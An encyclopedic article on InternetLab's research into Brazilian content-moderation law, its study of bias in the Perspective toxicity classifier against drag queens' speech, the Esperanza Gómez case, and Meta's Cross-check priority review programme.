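# InternetLab's research on platform content moderation, transparency and automated enforcement

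## InternetLab and Brazil's rules on content moderation

InternetLab is a non-profit research centre in São Paulo that has worked on human rights and digital technology since 2014. It publishes legal and social research, answers public consultations and sends briefs to courts. It has long studied content moderation, which is how platforms such as Facebook and YouTube decide what users may post and what to do about posts that break the rules. In *Armadilhas e caminhos na regulação da moderação de conteúdo* ("Traps and paths in the regulation of content moderation"), Monteiro, Brito Cruz and colleagues (2021) set out the centre's position on how Brazilian law should treat content moderation.

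Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro, the first author, and Thiago Oliva both served as free-expression coordinator during 2020. Iná Jost followed in 2022 and still held the post in 2023. Francisco Brito Cruz, the second author, was executive director in those years. Cetic.br's *ICT Panel* (2025) listed him under a consultancy, Nuvem, and Heloisa Massaro under InternetLab.

### Money from the platforms

InternetLab has received funding from companies it studies. It reported that the private sector provided 19.7% of its funding in 2020, when its funders included Google, Facebook and WhatsApp (InternetLab, 2021). The share fell to 10.33% in 2021, the year of the moderation report, when Google was an institutional funder and Facebook paid for projects (InternetLab, 2023). It was 11.54% in 2022, when project funders included Meta (Facebook's new name), Twitter and WhatsApp (InternetLab, 2024), and 9.35%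 in 2023, when TikTok funded projects and Google's Brazilian arm was still an institutional funder (InternetLab, 2025). By 2025 InternetLab listed Google, Meta and TikTok as former funders, though WhatsApp, which Meta owns, still paid for projects.

These percentages cover companies of every kind, so the share from platforms may be lower. Foundations supplied most of the budget, 63.78% in 2023, so InternetLab could probably survive losing any one platform's funding. But Google's institutional support is harder to keep separate from the research agenda than a grant for a single project. In 2020 InternetLab adopted a policy on funders, which it applies itself. The policy bars money that people could reasonably see as favouring private interests against the public interest, and requires a check involving the audit committee before InternetLab accepts large grants.

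The conflict of interest matters most where a conclusion suits the funders. The main conclusion of the 2021 report, that Brazil should not ban moderation, plainly does. But the same report also calls for legal duties that would cost platforms money, and it repeats InternetLab's research findings against a toxicity classifier built by Jigsaw, a Google unit. Its case against a ban rests mostly on statutes and a published draft, which anyone can check. InternetLab also has a tie to the federal government through João Brant, one of the five members of the assembly that elects its executive board, who left in 2023 to become secretary for digital policies.

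### What moderation is and how it goes wrong

Monteiro and colleagues define content moderation as the rules, procedures and systems that platforms use to remove posts, limit their reach or label them as disinformation, and to suspend or remove accounts. An earlier InternetLab report, from 2020, defined it more narrowly, as the process by which platforms act on accounts or content that violate their terms of use. Read strictly, the 2020 definition leaves out platforms' mistakes, since a post removed in error did not violate the terms. It also leaves out the writing of the rules, where many disputes start.

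A false positive is a post that a platform removes or flags even though it breaks no rule. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted pictures on Instagram showing symptoms of breast cancer, as part of the Pink October awareness campaign. Five of the eight photographs showed nipples. Facebook, Instagram's owner, expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer, but its automated system removed the post for nudity. The company admitted the error and restored the post in early December, after the campaign month had ended.

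A false negative is the opposite error, a post that stays up although it clearly breaks a rule. Monteiro and colleagues point to hate speech that stays online because software misreads the emotion and intention behind the words, though they give no specific case. The same weakness can lead a system to delete activists' posts, so both errors may affect the same people.

### From 24 hours' notice to a court order

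Before 2014 Brazil had no general internet law, and judges decided for themselves when a platform was liable for what its users posted. By 2012 the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the highest court for questions of federal statute, had settled on a rule called notice and takedown. If someone notified a platform of an unlawful post and the platform failed to remove it within 24 hours, the platform became liable for the damage together with the post's author.

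A platform risked paying damages if it left a post up but faced almost no risk if it took the post down, so the safe course was to remove it whether or not the complaint had merit. Monteiro and colleagues note that this favoured people and organisations with the resources to send legal notices. Brazil's courts also had few firm standards on free expression, which made the problem worse because a platform could not easily predict which posts a judge would protect.

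The Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014, moved decisions about disputed posts to the courts. Under its Article 19, a person who objected to a post had to persuade a judge, and the platform became liable only if it disobeyed the judge's order to remove it. Platforms could ignore weak complaints without risk, but people with strong complaints faced delays because they had to sue first. The law made a separate rule for sexual images shared without consent and left copyright claims to existing copyright law. Article 19 stayed in this form until the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's Supreme Court, narrowed it in 2025.

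These rules do not cover posts that a platform removes on its own initiative. Article 19 sets out when a platform is liable for leaving a post up. Before 2014, the worry was that legal threats would push platforms to delete too much, and platforms' own rules were not among the main concerns. The prevailing reading, which Monteiro and colleagues share, is that the law permits what it does not regulate.

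### The attempt to ban moderation in 2021

In May 2021 a draft presidential decree, prepared by the Ministry of Tourism, became public. It relied on a different reading of Article 19, that if platforms are not liable for a post until a court orders its removal, they may not remove it without such an order. The draft barred platforms from restricting posts or accounts without a court order, with listed exceptions, and its penalties went as far as ending a company's operations in Brazil.

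The inference is weak because a rule that spares someone from liability for not acting does not forbid them to act. Article 19 was meant to relieve platforms of pressure to delete content, not to force them to host it. The government also relied on Article 8 of the Marco Civil, which voids contract terms that violate freedom of expression. On this view, the decree merely spelled out what the article already required. Monteiro and colleagues reply that a decree exists to carry out a law faithfully, and that the legislature should make choices this hard after open debate. The Marco Civil itself had gone through public consultation, guided by principles from the Comitê Gestor da Internet (CGI.br), a steering committee with members from government, companies, research and civil society.

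The government then tried a stronger instrument, a provisional measure, which has the force of law immediately, while Congress considers it. President Jair Bolsonaro signed Provisional Measure 1.068 on 6 September 2021, the eve of demonstrations planned for Independence Day. It limited the grounds on which social networks could remove posts or suspend accounts and set penalties for breaches, according to the Senado Federal's *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória*. Platforms now needed "just cause", and Brasil de Fato reported that this included a user's breach of obligations, accounts that impersonated others to deceive the public, and compliance with a court order. Congresso em Foco quoted another clause, which banned moderation criteria that amounted to political, ideological, scientific, artistic or religious censorship.

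The measure lasted eight days. CGI.br (2021) called an extraordinary meeting on 13 September to debate it. Several challenges reached the STF, and InternetLab (2021) petitioned to join one of them, ADI 6991, citing its earlier studies of how Brazilian courts treat humour online. *Provisional Presidential Decree establishing rules for moderation of social media accounts* (Licks Attorneys, 2021) records that Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure on 14 September. The same day, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco returned it to Bolsonaro through an act of the Congresso Nacional (2021), ending its progress through Congress, though one news report dates the return to the 15th. *Devolução da MP 1068 de 2021 para o Poder Executivo* (Senado Federal) lists the reasons for the return, including that the Constitution does not allow provisional measures on political rights or elections and that Congress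 was already working on a bill on the same subject, PL 2630/2020. Bolsonaro then submitted the same content as an ordinary bill, according to Congresso em Foco (2021).

The measure therefore failed largely on procedural grounds. InternetLab's August report, which targeted the May draft, had addressed the separate question of whether a ban on moderation would be a good idea if Congress passed it properly.

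### The case against a ban

The most practical objection to the draft concerns spam. In the first quarter of 2021, more than 80% of the channels that YouTube removed had broken its rules on spam, fraud or misleading content, and Facebook reported removing nearly a billion items in the same period. Most spam is legal, and one advertisement for homemade cakes harms nobody, but a feed containing nothing else is useless. The draft would have required a platform to get a court order for each item outside the exceptions. The removal figures are the companies' own and show only volume, but that is enough for an argument about whether judges could handle the work. Monteiro and colleagues argue that adding spam to the exceptions would only partly fix the problem, because spammers study any closed list and work around it, so platforms need some discretion.

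The report argues more broadly that moderation creates different kinds of places. Twitter allowed nudity and Facebook mostly did not, and users of each knew what to expect. Monteiro and colleagues compare a concert hall with a club. People go to both for the music, but different rules on noise make for different evenings. The Marco Civil's definition of an internet application is also so broad that it covers sites very unlike social media. TudoGostoso, a Brazilian recipe site, could not have removed a lawful poem posted among the recipes.

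This second argument is weaker against a narrower law. The September measure addressed social networks, so the example of a recipe site is a poor reason not to regulate Facebook. The argument still applies in part, because social networks also differ from one another, and a single legal standard for what they may remove would make them more alike.

The draft's supporters treated moderation without a court order as censorship, yet its exceptions let platforms go on removing nudity, depictions of drug use and lessons in breaking into computer systems. Much of that is lawful in Brazil, and some of it is art, scholarship or security training. If removing lawful speech is censorship, it is hard to see why these kinds deserved less protection than others. Monteiro and colleagues add that the American Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, both binding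 on Brazil, require restrictions on expression to be set out in law, and that a presidential decree is not a statute.

Vague exceptions also allow what the report calls capture. Under the draft, a platform faced penalties for removing a post that the rules protected and for leaving up one that they did not. If a post was doubtful, the platform would consider how the enforcing agency was likely to judge it. If that agency answers to the president, a cautious platform is lenient towards threats from the government's supporters, and perhaps treats footage of a protest as praise for a criminal organisation. The report predicts this but offers no case where it happened. The prediction follows the same logic as the complaint against the 24-hour rule, that a company facing a penalty on an uncertain question will side with whoever can impose it. This logic applies to any regulator close to the government,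 including one that enforces rules InternetLab would like. Monteiro and colleagues accept this, insist on independent oversight, and admit that Brazil in 2021 had no obvious body to provide it.

The draft also relied on copyright, on the theory that users own their posts and platforms therefore may not remove them. According to the report, copyright covers only works with some originality, which excludes a tweet wishing someone a happy birthday. Even when a post is protected, the user's licence allows the platform to show it but does not require it to. The copyright approach reappeared in the Presidência da República's *Medida Provisória nº 1.068, de 6 de setembro de 2021* (2021), which amended the copyright law along with the Marco Civil.

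### Private power, and why Wikipedia is different

Many of the decree's opponents shared the complaint behind it, that a handful of companies decide what very large populations can say online and explain little about how they do it. When platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron voiced concern, though neither was an ally of his.

InternetLab accepts much of this. Monteiro and colleagues write that the draft rightly recognised that users have rights against platforms but went too far. They reject the idea that companies the size of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter may set and apply rules as owners accountable to nobody, and they liken some social networks to governors of almost public spaces. They disagree with the government about the remedy. They would leave moderation decisions with the companies, which the draft did not, and regulate how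 companies make them through notice, appeal and public reporting. They also warn that very demanding duties could entrench the largest firms, since only they could afford to comply.

InternetLab argued in 2020 that users should not have the same rights on every platform. *Uma solução única para toda a internet?* ("A single solution for the whole internet?", 2020), by Thiago Oliva, Victor Pavarin Tavares and Mariana Valente, examined what PL 2630/2020, the bill then before Congress, would mean for "knowledge platforms" such as Wikipedia, the Internet Archive and GitHub. According to InternetLab's summary, rules that legislators write with the big commercial platforms in mind can do unintended damage to platforms that work differently.

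Facebook's staff and software enforce its rules, while volunteer editors do most of the enforcement on Wikipedia, by undoing one another's changes and occasionally banning a vandal or an advertiser. It makes sense to give people a claim against Facebook when it removes their posts, because the posts are their own speech. A sentence in a Wikipedia article is a contribution to a shared text, and the other editors are closer to co-authors than to a government. If each contributor could assert a legal right to keep their sentence, Wikipedia could no longer maintain its standards of reliability and relevance. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, does not appear among InternetLab's funders for 2020, when the warning came out, but InternetLab lists Wikimedia as a project funder for 2021, when Monteiro and colleagues repeated it.

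## Automated detection and its errors

On large commercial platforms, software often examines a post before any person does. *Ethical scaling for content moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, 2023) describes two methods. The simpler one compares new posts with a database of material that people have already labelled. The other, machine learning, finds statistical patterns in labelled examples and uses them to judge new posts. InternetLab's main study of automated enforcement (the use of software to detect posts or act on them) tested Perspective, a machine-learning tool. Jigsaw has offered Perspective free since 2017, and at its peak the tool handled 500 million requests a day.

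### From a post to a score

To build a text classifier, a company has people label a large set of comments as toxic or not. A program then learns which words and phrases tend to go with each label. It gives each new comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1, meant to estimate how likely readers are to find the comment toxic.

Any fault in the labels passes into the scores. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found that the labelling scheme required only one of the two, so a rude joke that everyone enjoyed could count as toxic. Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it targets or what came before, so the same words get the same score between friends as between enemies.

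Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) treats a score of 0.8 as a sign that about 80% of users would find the text toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the score does not measure agreement among readers, and Jigsaw adjusted it to a set of comments of which half were toxic. Toxic comments rarely make up such a large share of real discussions. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that set, the odds would be 4 to 1. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same score would imply odds of 4 to 19, or about a 17% chance that the comment is toxic.

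### Setting the threshold

A score has no effect until a platform chooses a threshold, above which it removes a post, hides it or sends it to a reviewer. Some researchers have used a threshold of 0.7. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) showed LGBTQIA+ readers a post that strings together playful variations on "gay", "queer" and a homophobic slur. They asked whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the readers' community. Perspective, which scores posts for "identity attack" as well as toxicity and other attributes, gave the post an identity attack score 0.72 higher than the share of readers who said yes. The score was therefore at least 0.72, so a platform that removes posts scoring above 0.7 would remove this one.

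A Brazilian fact-checker told Udupa and colleagues about a hoax which claimed that Joe Biden had put an LGBTQI+ person in charge of education and remarked that this was the kind of person who would take care of "our children". The hostility is plain to anyone who knows the slander behind it, but the post has no slur, threat or swear word for a classifier to detect. In the same project, Indian passages that relied on coded or indirect wording scored below 0.1. Catching posts like these would require a threshold so low that a platform would also remove a great many harmless ones.

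Raising the confidence threshold for removing posts produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require higher confidence before its software removed a post. It also said that its systems would stop searching for every kind of violation and focus on illegal and severe ones, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. It would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. The company estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. The changes should spare some harmless posts, but they leave targets of abuse to report more of it themselves.

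### The drag queen study

InternetLab's researchers tested Perspective on people whose friendly speech often sounds hostile. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes built on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", the use of apparent insults to build closeness. Drag queens have a form of it called "reading", which McKinnon studied in the backstage talk of four performers in *Building a thick skin for each other* (2017). On this theory, LGBTQ people also use mock impoliteness to cope with hostility from outside, so a filter that removes it takes away a defence against the abuse the filter is supposed to reduce.

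The team, which released its first results in 2019, collected tweets from 80 drag queens who had appeared on the American television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race*. For comparison, it added a few other prominent accounts, including those of Donald Trump, Michelle Obama and a handful of white nationalists, such as the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. It then ran the roughly 114,000 English-language tweets through Perspective and averaged each account's scores.

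The drag queens' average scores ranged from about 0.17 to 0.38, and the white nationalists' from about 0.21 to 0.29. A significant number of drag queens scored higher than the white nationalists, though others scored lower. InternetLab later made a stronger claim, telling a Colombian court that the tool rated drag queens' profiles as potentially more toxic than white supremacists'. The overlapping ranges do not support that claim about the two groups as a whole.

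The comparison of ranges is the weakest part of the study. A group of 80 accounts is more likely than a handful to include a few with unusually high averages, even if both groups write in much the same way. Prominent white nationalists may also avoid slurs to keep their accounts. The averages are also a poor guide to removals, because platforms act on single posts and every average in the study was far below 0.7.

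A browser filter using Perspective would have hidden 3,925 of the drag queens' tweets, about 3.4% of all the tweets in the sample. Some of these tweets may have been abusive, so the count does not measure false positives, but it indicates how much speech such a filter could affect.

The strongest evidence comes from the researchers' own reading of the tweets. Dias Oliva and colleagues found that Perspective missed the social context and failed to recognise words that are usually offensive but mean something else in LGBTQ speech. The tool also treated "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" as potentially toxic whatever the context, so people could raise their own toxicity scores by saying who they were. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Jigsaw had found the same fault in its early tests, when "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

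All the drag queens were American and the tweets were in English, so the study cannot show how Perspective handled Brazilian users. The study is good evidence that Perspective, a widely used classifier, misclassified LGBTQ speech. Perspective was not Twitter's own moderation system, so the study provides no evidence that Twitter removed any particular drag queen's posts.

### What later tests found

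*SLAyiNG* (2025) introduces a collection of queer slang checked by community members. It gives a cleaner measure of false positives because every example in the test was harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, one classifier flagged 7.81% of the examples and another flagged 31.16%. The problem therefore extends beyond Perspective, but its size depends heavily on the classifier. Reclaimed slurs, which the groups they once targeted now use for themselves, scored highest, though some other terms scored as high, many of them drag slang such as "throw shade".

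*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) examined false negatives using dogwhistles, coded terms whose hostile meaning only some readers recognise. The researchers filled hateful template sentences with dogwhistles, slurs or the ordinary names of groups, and ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective. Sentences with dogwhistles got lower scores for toxicity and identity attack than the others. Some slurs, especially antisemitic ones, also scored lower than the ordinary name of the group, perhaps because the tool did not recognise them. Dogwhistles therefore make it easy to evade a filter like this on purpose, but people joking with friends have no reason to disguise their words.

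Chance and colleagues found that members of a community disagree about their own reclaimed words. The study's 21 annotators came from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, and each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their group. Agreement never rose above 0.33 on any question, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.17 to 0.20 on whether a system should report a post written by a member of the group. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not apply to other people. But if readers from the same community disagree this much, neither a set of labels nor a human reviewer will satisfy all of them.

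The annotators also judged each post twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group and once assuming that the author did not. For the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.42 on average when they assumed the author was Black, and by 0.14 when they assumed the author was not. In practice, the tool scored posts by Black users of the word much as readers would judge posts by outsiders. The pattern was weaker for the homophobic slur, and it reversed for "bitch", which has become ordinary in American speech.

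There is less evidence for Brazil. Udupa and colleagues used Perspective to score 5,245 Portuguese passages that Brazilian fact-checkers had collected from WhatsApp groups as examples of extreme speech. The passages that the fact-checkers had labelled derogatory averaged 0.85 for toxicity, compared with 0.63 for derogatory passages in German and 0.48 for those in English. Perspective may have detected Brazilian abuse well, or it may have given high scores to Portuguese in general. The test included no harmless posts, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The second is plausible, since Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A test of harmless posts by Brazilian LGBTQ users would be the closest equivalent to the drag queen study.

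### Newer models and the end of Perspective

Large language models can consider a written policy and context along with the post, which older classifiers could not. An informal retest used 20 examples from the drag queen paper: ten harmless posts that Perspective had wrongly flagged and ten polite but hateful ones. Standard toxicity models had improved somewhat but still struggled. Language models given a definition of hate speech got roughly 70% to 80% right on the first attempt, and did very well when they reasoned step by step over a dozen or more attempts. With only 20 posts, each answer changes the result by five percentage points, and running a model a dozen times on every post would be expensive for a large platform.

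USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research by two doctoral students, Dorn and Kezar, who found that language models also routinely mislabelled queer and non-binary people's speech as harmful, particularly when it contained reclaimed slurs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their 2024 error rates are a poor guide to today's. But a better model still needs information about who is speaking to whom, which the platform has to supply. Hartmann and colleagues add that when a model applies a written policy, whoever writes the policy has the power to define toxicity.

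Perspective will operate until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. The closure will make the drag queen study impossible to repeat on the same system, though Jigsaw's unannounced updates had already made this difficult. When researchers rescored one well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can keep studying its behaviour.

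### Two cases before the Oversight Board

Errors in image moderation led to two decisions by the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review some of its moderation decisions and advise on policy. One concerned the Brazilian breast cancer post that Instagram's software removed in October 2020. Facebook restored the post only after the Board had selected the case, then argued that the Board should no longer hear it. In January 2021 the Board ruled that the removal was wrong. The software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in the image, and the Board urged the company to improve its detection of text in pictures. Engineers could fix this error because the rule was clear and the missing context was written on the picture.

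The other case concerned a couple who identified as transgender and non-binary and were raising money for gender-affirming surgery. They posted bare-chested photographs of themselves on Instagram, with tape over their nipples. Meta removed the posts, and the Board overturned the removals and called for better moderation guidance. InternetLab submitted a comment in the case and later discussed it in its brief to the Colombian court, *Contribuição do InternetLab ao Expediente T-8.764.298*, by Brito Cruz, Martins and colleagues. In the brief, InternetLab argues that platforms need to get better at analysing context, especially for marginalised groups, who suffer more than others from such mistakes. Meta's rules already made exceptions for images of gender-affirming surgery, but the company kept removing trans and non-binary users' posts about it.

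The couple's case is weaker evidence about automation than the breast cancer case. Meta's software flagged the posts, but users also reported them, and the company reviewed them several times before removing them under its rule on sexual solicitation. An unclear rule can mislead human reviewers as well as software, so replacing one with the other would not have solved the problem.

### The Esperanza Gómez case

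InternetLab wrote the brief for a case that Esperanza Gómez, a Colombian adult film actress, brought against Meta for deleting her Instagram account, which had more than five million followers. Colombia's Constitutional Court asked how platforms use AI in moderation, whether the tools are biased and what could correct them. It also asked how platforms avoid becoming gateways to pornography elsewhere.

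Brito Cruz and colleagues argue in their brief that large platforms cannot moderate without automation. They cite an estimate by Domo, a software company, that people post 147,000 photographs on Facebook every minute, which is about 212 million a day. If each reviewer spent ten seconds on a photograph and worked eight hours without a break, Facebook would need about 73,500 reviewers every day for photographs alone. Their word "impossible" is perhaps too strong for a company of Meta's size, but the cost would be enormous and reviewers working at that speed would make many mistakes. The argument suits Meta, which had funded InternetLab projects in 2022, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

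The brief also argues that companies can reduce these systems' errors but never eliminate them. Training data may be incomplete, biased or out of date, and even good data cannot cover future situations, because people keep changing how they use words. The later research on reclaimed slurs supports this, and suggests that errors also persist because people in the affected group disagree about how to judge some posts.

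InternetLab therefore wants qualified people to supervise the software and review its decisions, with extra review for vulnerable groups and a right of appeal. It also asks platforms to consult local experts and keep investing in their tools. Hartmann and colleagues, however, report that platforms have cut their moderation workforces since 2024.

The brief suggests that user feedback could help the software keep improving. This proposal needs more care because, as the brief itself warns, software can pick up bias from users' behaviour. If hostile users report drag queens or trans people in large numbers, a system that learns from those reports will get worse.

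The court had asked in particular about bias against women who do paid sexual work outside the platform. InternetLab answered by citing the drag queen study and the removals of trans users' photographs, neither of which concerns such women. The evidence makes a similar bias against them plausible but does not establish it. InternetLab takes no position in the brief on whether Meta was right to delete Gómez's account.

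On 12 June 2025, the Corte Constitucional ruled in *Sentencia T-256 de 2025* that Meta had violated Gómez's fundamental rights. The court described the judgment as its first broad treatment of content moderation. Meta had deleted her Instagram account without a clear and transparent justification and had treated similar accounts differently, according to the BBC's *Colombian court rules Meta was wrong to bar porn star's Instagram account*. Either fault could come from software or staff, so Gómez could win without proving that an algorithm was biased. Observacom's *Historic ruling in Colombia on platform content moderation* reports that the court ordered clear rules, transparency and due process in platforms' decisions, which is close to what InternetLab had recommended.

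Meta published the judgment's conclusions, as the court had ordered, in *Colombian Constitutional Court* (2026), a notice updated on 6 April. It added that it had asked the full court to annul the judgment and was still waiting for a decision.

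## Human review, priority lists and appeals

When software or another user flags a post, what happens next can depend on who wrote it. On Facebook and Instagram, most flagged posts get a quick decision. If software or a reviewer finds that a post breaks a rule, Meta removes it or covers it with a warning screen, and may also penalise the account. Few posts reach staff who can weigh context or make an exception for newsworthy content. According to the Oversight Board's December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Only about 0.01% of the posts it marked for enforcement reached such staff through Cross-check, its programme for preventing mistaken removals.

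### Inside Cross-check

Cross-check is an example of what InternetLab calls layered moderation, in which certain users or posts get an extra stage of review. At the time of the Board's opinion, Meta kept lists of accounts whose flagged posts always got this review. The lists covered politicians and governments, media organisations, businesses and creators (including advertisers), and people involved in major world events. They also covered accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake, that posed a legal risk or whose posts were already under review. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake, which favoured people who could already get the company's attention.

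A flagged post from a listed account stayed up, and a regional team that knew the country and language reviewed it. If that team found a violation, the post went to the Early Response Team, which could apply exceptions but relied on translations and on the regional team for context. Hard cases could then go to legal, communications and public policy staff, and finally to Meta's leadership. A post could go through five reviews, counting the one that flagged it, before Meta acted.

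If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up permanently. This protects harmless posts but gives harmful ones more chances to stay up. If each reviewer independently cleared one violating post in ten by mistake, two extra reviews would clear 19% of violating posts, and four would clear 34%.

Meta reviewed potentially more harmful posts first, so possible hate speech went ahead of spam, and it aimed for the regional team to finish within 12 to 120 hours. But a final decision took more than five days on average, with averages of about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Users could still like and share these posts in the meantime, and Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views while it is new.

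Users who were not on a list had a smaller chance of extra review. In 2021 Meta began using a program to rank flagged posts from any account by the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the likelihood of a mistake, the expected audience and the identity of the poster. But the regional teams had to deal with the listed accounts first. If nobody reached an unlisted user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. When reviewers reached these posts in early 2022, they cleared 70% to 80% of them. This suggests that Meta removed many harmless posts because it had too few reviewers, although the figure is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, since the program selected posts that were likely mistakes.

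### Neymar's posts and the Board's advice

In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar responded publicly to a rape accusation by posting nude images of his accuser without her consent. Meta's rules clearly prohibited this, but the posts stayed up for more than 24 hours and drew about 56 million views, which InternetLab later reported as 56 million people. Meta blamed a backlog of reviews.

According to the Board's opinion, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, Meta only removed the content, when it would normally have disabled the account. Meta later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games on Facebook. The deal is a good reason to keep people who manage business relationships away from such decisions, though it does not prove that Meta spared the account for commercial reasons.

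The public learned about Meta's Cross-check programme in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board accepted that a company moderating on Meta's scale needs some way to catch mistakes, but concluded that Cross-check served business interests more directly than human rights. Meta could not show that the programme's decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta should prioritise speech that matters for human rights, review it separately from business partners' posts, and hide the most harmful material while reviewers consider it.

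Meta agreed to carry out 11 recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five and was still assessing one, according to Gulf Today's *Meta to modify its controversial cross check programme on Facebook Instagram* (2023). Meta promised to clear the backlog and to use reviewers who speak the relevant language where possible. It said it already removed some extremely harmful posts before the extra review was complete. It publishes the categories of account on its lists but not the detailed criteria, because it fears people would exploit them.

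Meta also refused to let users apply for a place on the list or to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that a public mark would make them targets. This is a serious concern for human rights defenders, but it is less convincing for the accounts the Board wanted to mark, mainly those of politicians, state bodies, media organisations and business partners. Other listed users could have chosen whether to be marked.

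Most of Meta's replies are commitments, so they are weak evidence of what changed. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* gives better evidence about a separate list, which exempted accounts from certain penalties. It says that Meta cut this list by more than half. The priority lists remain, under a new name since April 2024. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table updated in June 2026, includes a newer request to seek out and list journalists in places that repress the media. Meta accepted this request in part in January 2026 and was still working on it in June.

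### InternetLab's study of layered moderation

InternetLab began its own research on these systems in early 2022. In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2023), Brito Cruz, Lana and Jost ask whether platforms should give some users or posts extra review and, if so, how to do it fairly. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups and others, supported the work through a one-year fellowship, according to a blog post of the same title by Brito Cruz and Jost (2023). Meta, one of InternetLab's funders at the time, was also a GNI member.

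The researchers held two focus groups, each with seven people from Latin America. One included influencers and people who worked on elections, disinformation or journalism, and the other was made up of digital rights specialists from universities and civil society. Participants described mistakes they had experienced or seen and how the platforms had responded. They then discussed whether a system like Cross-check was necessary, whom it should serve, whether it helped or harmed free expression, and who should set the criteria.

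Many of the participants' complaints were about context. One participant from a small country felt that moderators neither knew nor valued the country's circumstances. Another belonged to a Facebook group where Black people discussed politics, and said that Facebook treated many of the discussions as aggressive. Participants also said that platforms removed content, including posts and hashtags about protests in Colombia, without giving a factual explanation, which made the decisions hard to contest. Small creators could wait weeks for a reply, or never get one.

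In one account, a Brazilian television host with 7 million followers made a violently hostile statement about LGBTQIA+ people on Instagram. Campaigners criticised it in a post on Instagram and Facebook. Facebook removed their post within minutes, while the host's statement stayed up. The campaigners contacted Meta without success. Meta restored the post only after one of its partners, an LGBTQIA+ organisation, intervened, which in effect gave the campaigners informal priority. By then the campaign had lost momentum.

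Fourteen selected participants can show that such problems occur and explain why they matter, but not how common the problems are in Latin America or whether Meta makes more mistakes there than elsewhere. The participants were also unusually knowledgeable about platforms, and the study gives only their side of each dispute. The discussions could not test whether extra review leads to better decisions, which is the evidence the Board had found missing.

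Brito Cruz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that layered moderation must exist, mainly because treating everyone identically can be unfair. Journalists and activists attract organised attacks and false reports, so the ordinary process may silence them more often. Extra review also gives people with local knowledge a chance to correct a global rule, for instance on nudity in images of Indigenous people.

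The argument against priority review is that it can lead to different rules for different users, even when the same standards formally apply to everyone. A user whose posts reach staff with the power to make exceptions will get more of them. Companies can also use the system to protect business partners or avoid embarrassment, and may earn money while a popular but harmful post waits for review. The researchers compare priority review to airport boarding. Few people mind if elderly passengers and parents with babies go first, but a queue that mostly serves premium customers is harder to defend.

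InternetLab makes five recommendations for keeping the benefits of priority lists without the favouritism. Platforms should publish their criteria for listing users, along with aggregate data on who is listed, by category, region, gender and race. They should explain how users join or leave a list and whether users can apply. They should consider local conditions, such as high rates of violence against human rights defenders. They should also regularly publish results, including false positives, false negatives and the number of decisions that the extra review reversed.

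The proposal to publish data without names came from participants' fear of exposing activists. InternetLab would withhold everyone's names, which makes its position weaker than the Board's. Percentages by category would not have revealed that Neymar's posts were getting special treatment. A better rule would protect the names of people at risk and disclose those of politicians and large advertisers.

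The conclusion that layered moderation should exist suits Meta, but the demand for public criteria does not.

### Notice and appeal

Most users will never be on a priority list, so they depend on being able to contest decisions. Monteiro and colleagues set out rules for this in 2021, drawing on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil society standards. Under these rules, a platform that restricts a post should show the user the post's address or an excerpt, identify the specific rule, and explain how to appeal. It should also say how it detected the post, whether through software, another user's report, a specially trusted reporter or a demand from the authorities.

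Someone who took no part in the original decision should review the appeal. The user should be able to add information, and the platform should give its decision and reasons in writing. Monteiro and colleagues argue that this process restrains platforms without requiring the law to define every kind of post they may remove. It also gives users a record they can take to court.

These rules would have helped the campaigners who criticised the television host. A proper notice would have told them which rule Facebook thought they had broken and whether the host's followers had reported them. If the problem was that their post repeated hostile words to condemn them, they could have explained this to a new reviewer. They would not have needed a well-connected organisation to speak for them.

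The appeal rules set no deadline, and a campaign post restored after a month is nearly useless. The rules also don't address the host's original statement, because they protect only people whose posts a platform removes. People who report abuse and get no result need a separate right to challenge a decision to leave a post up.

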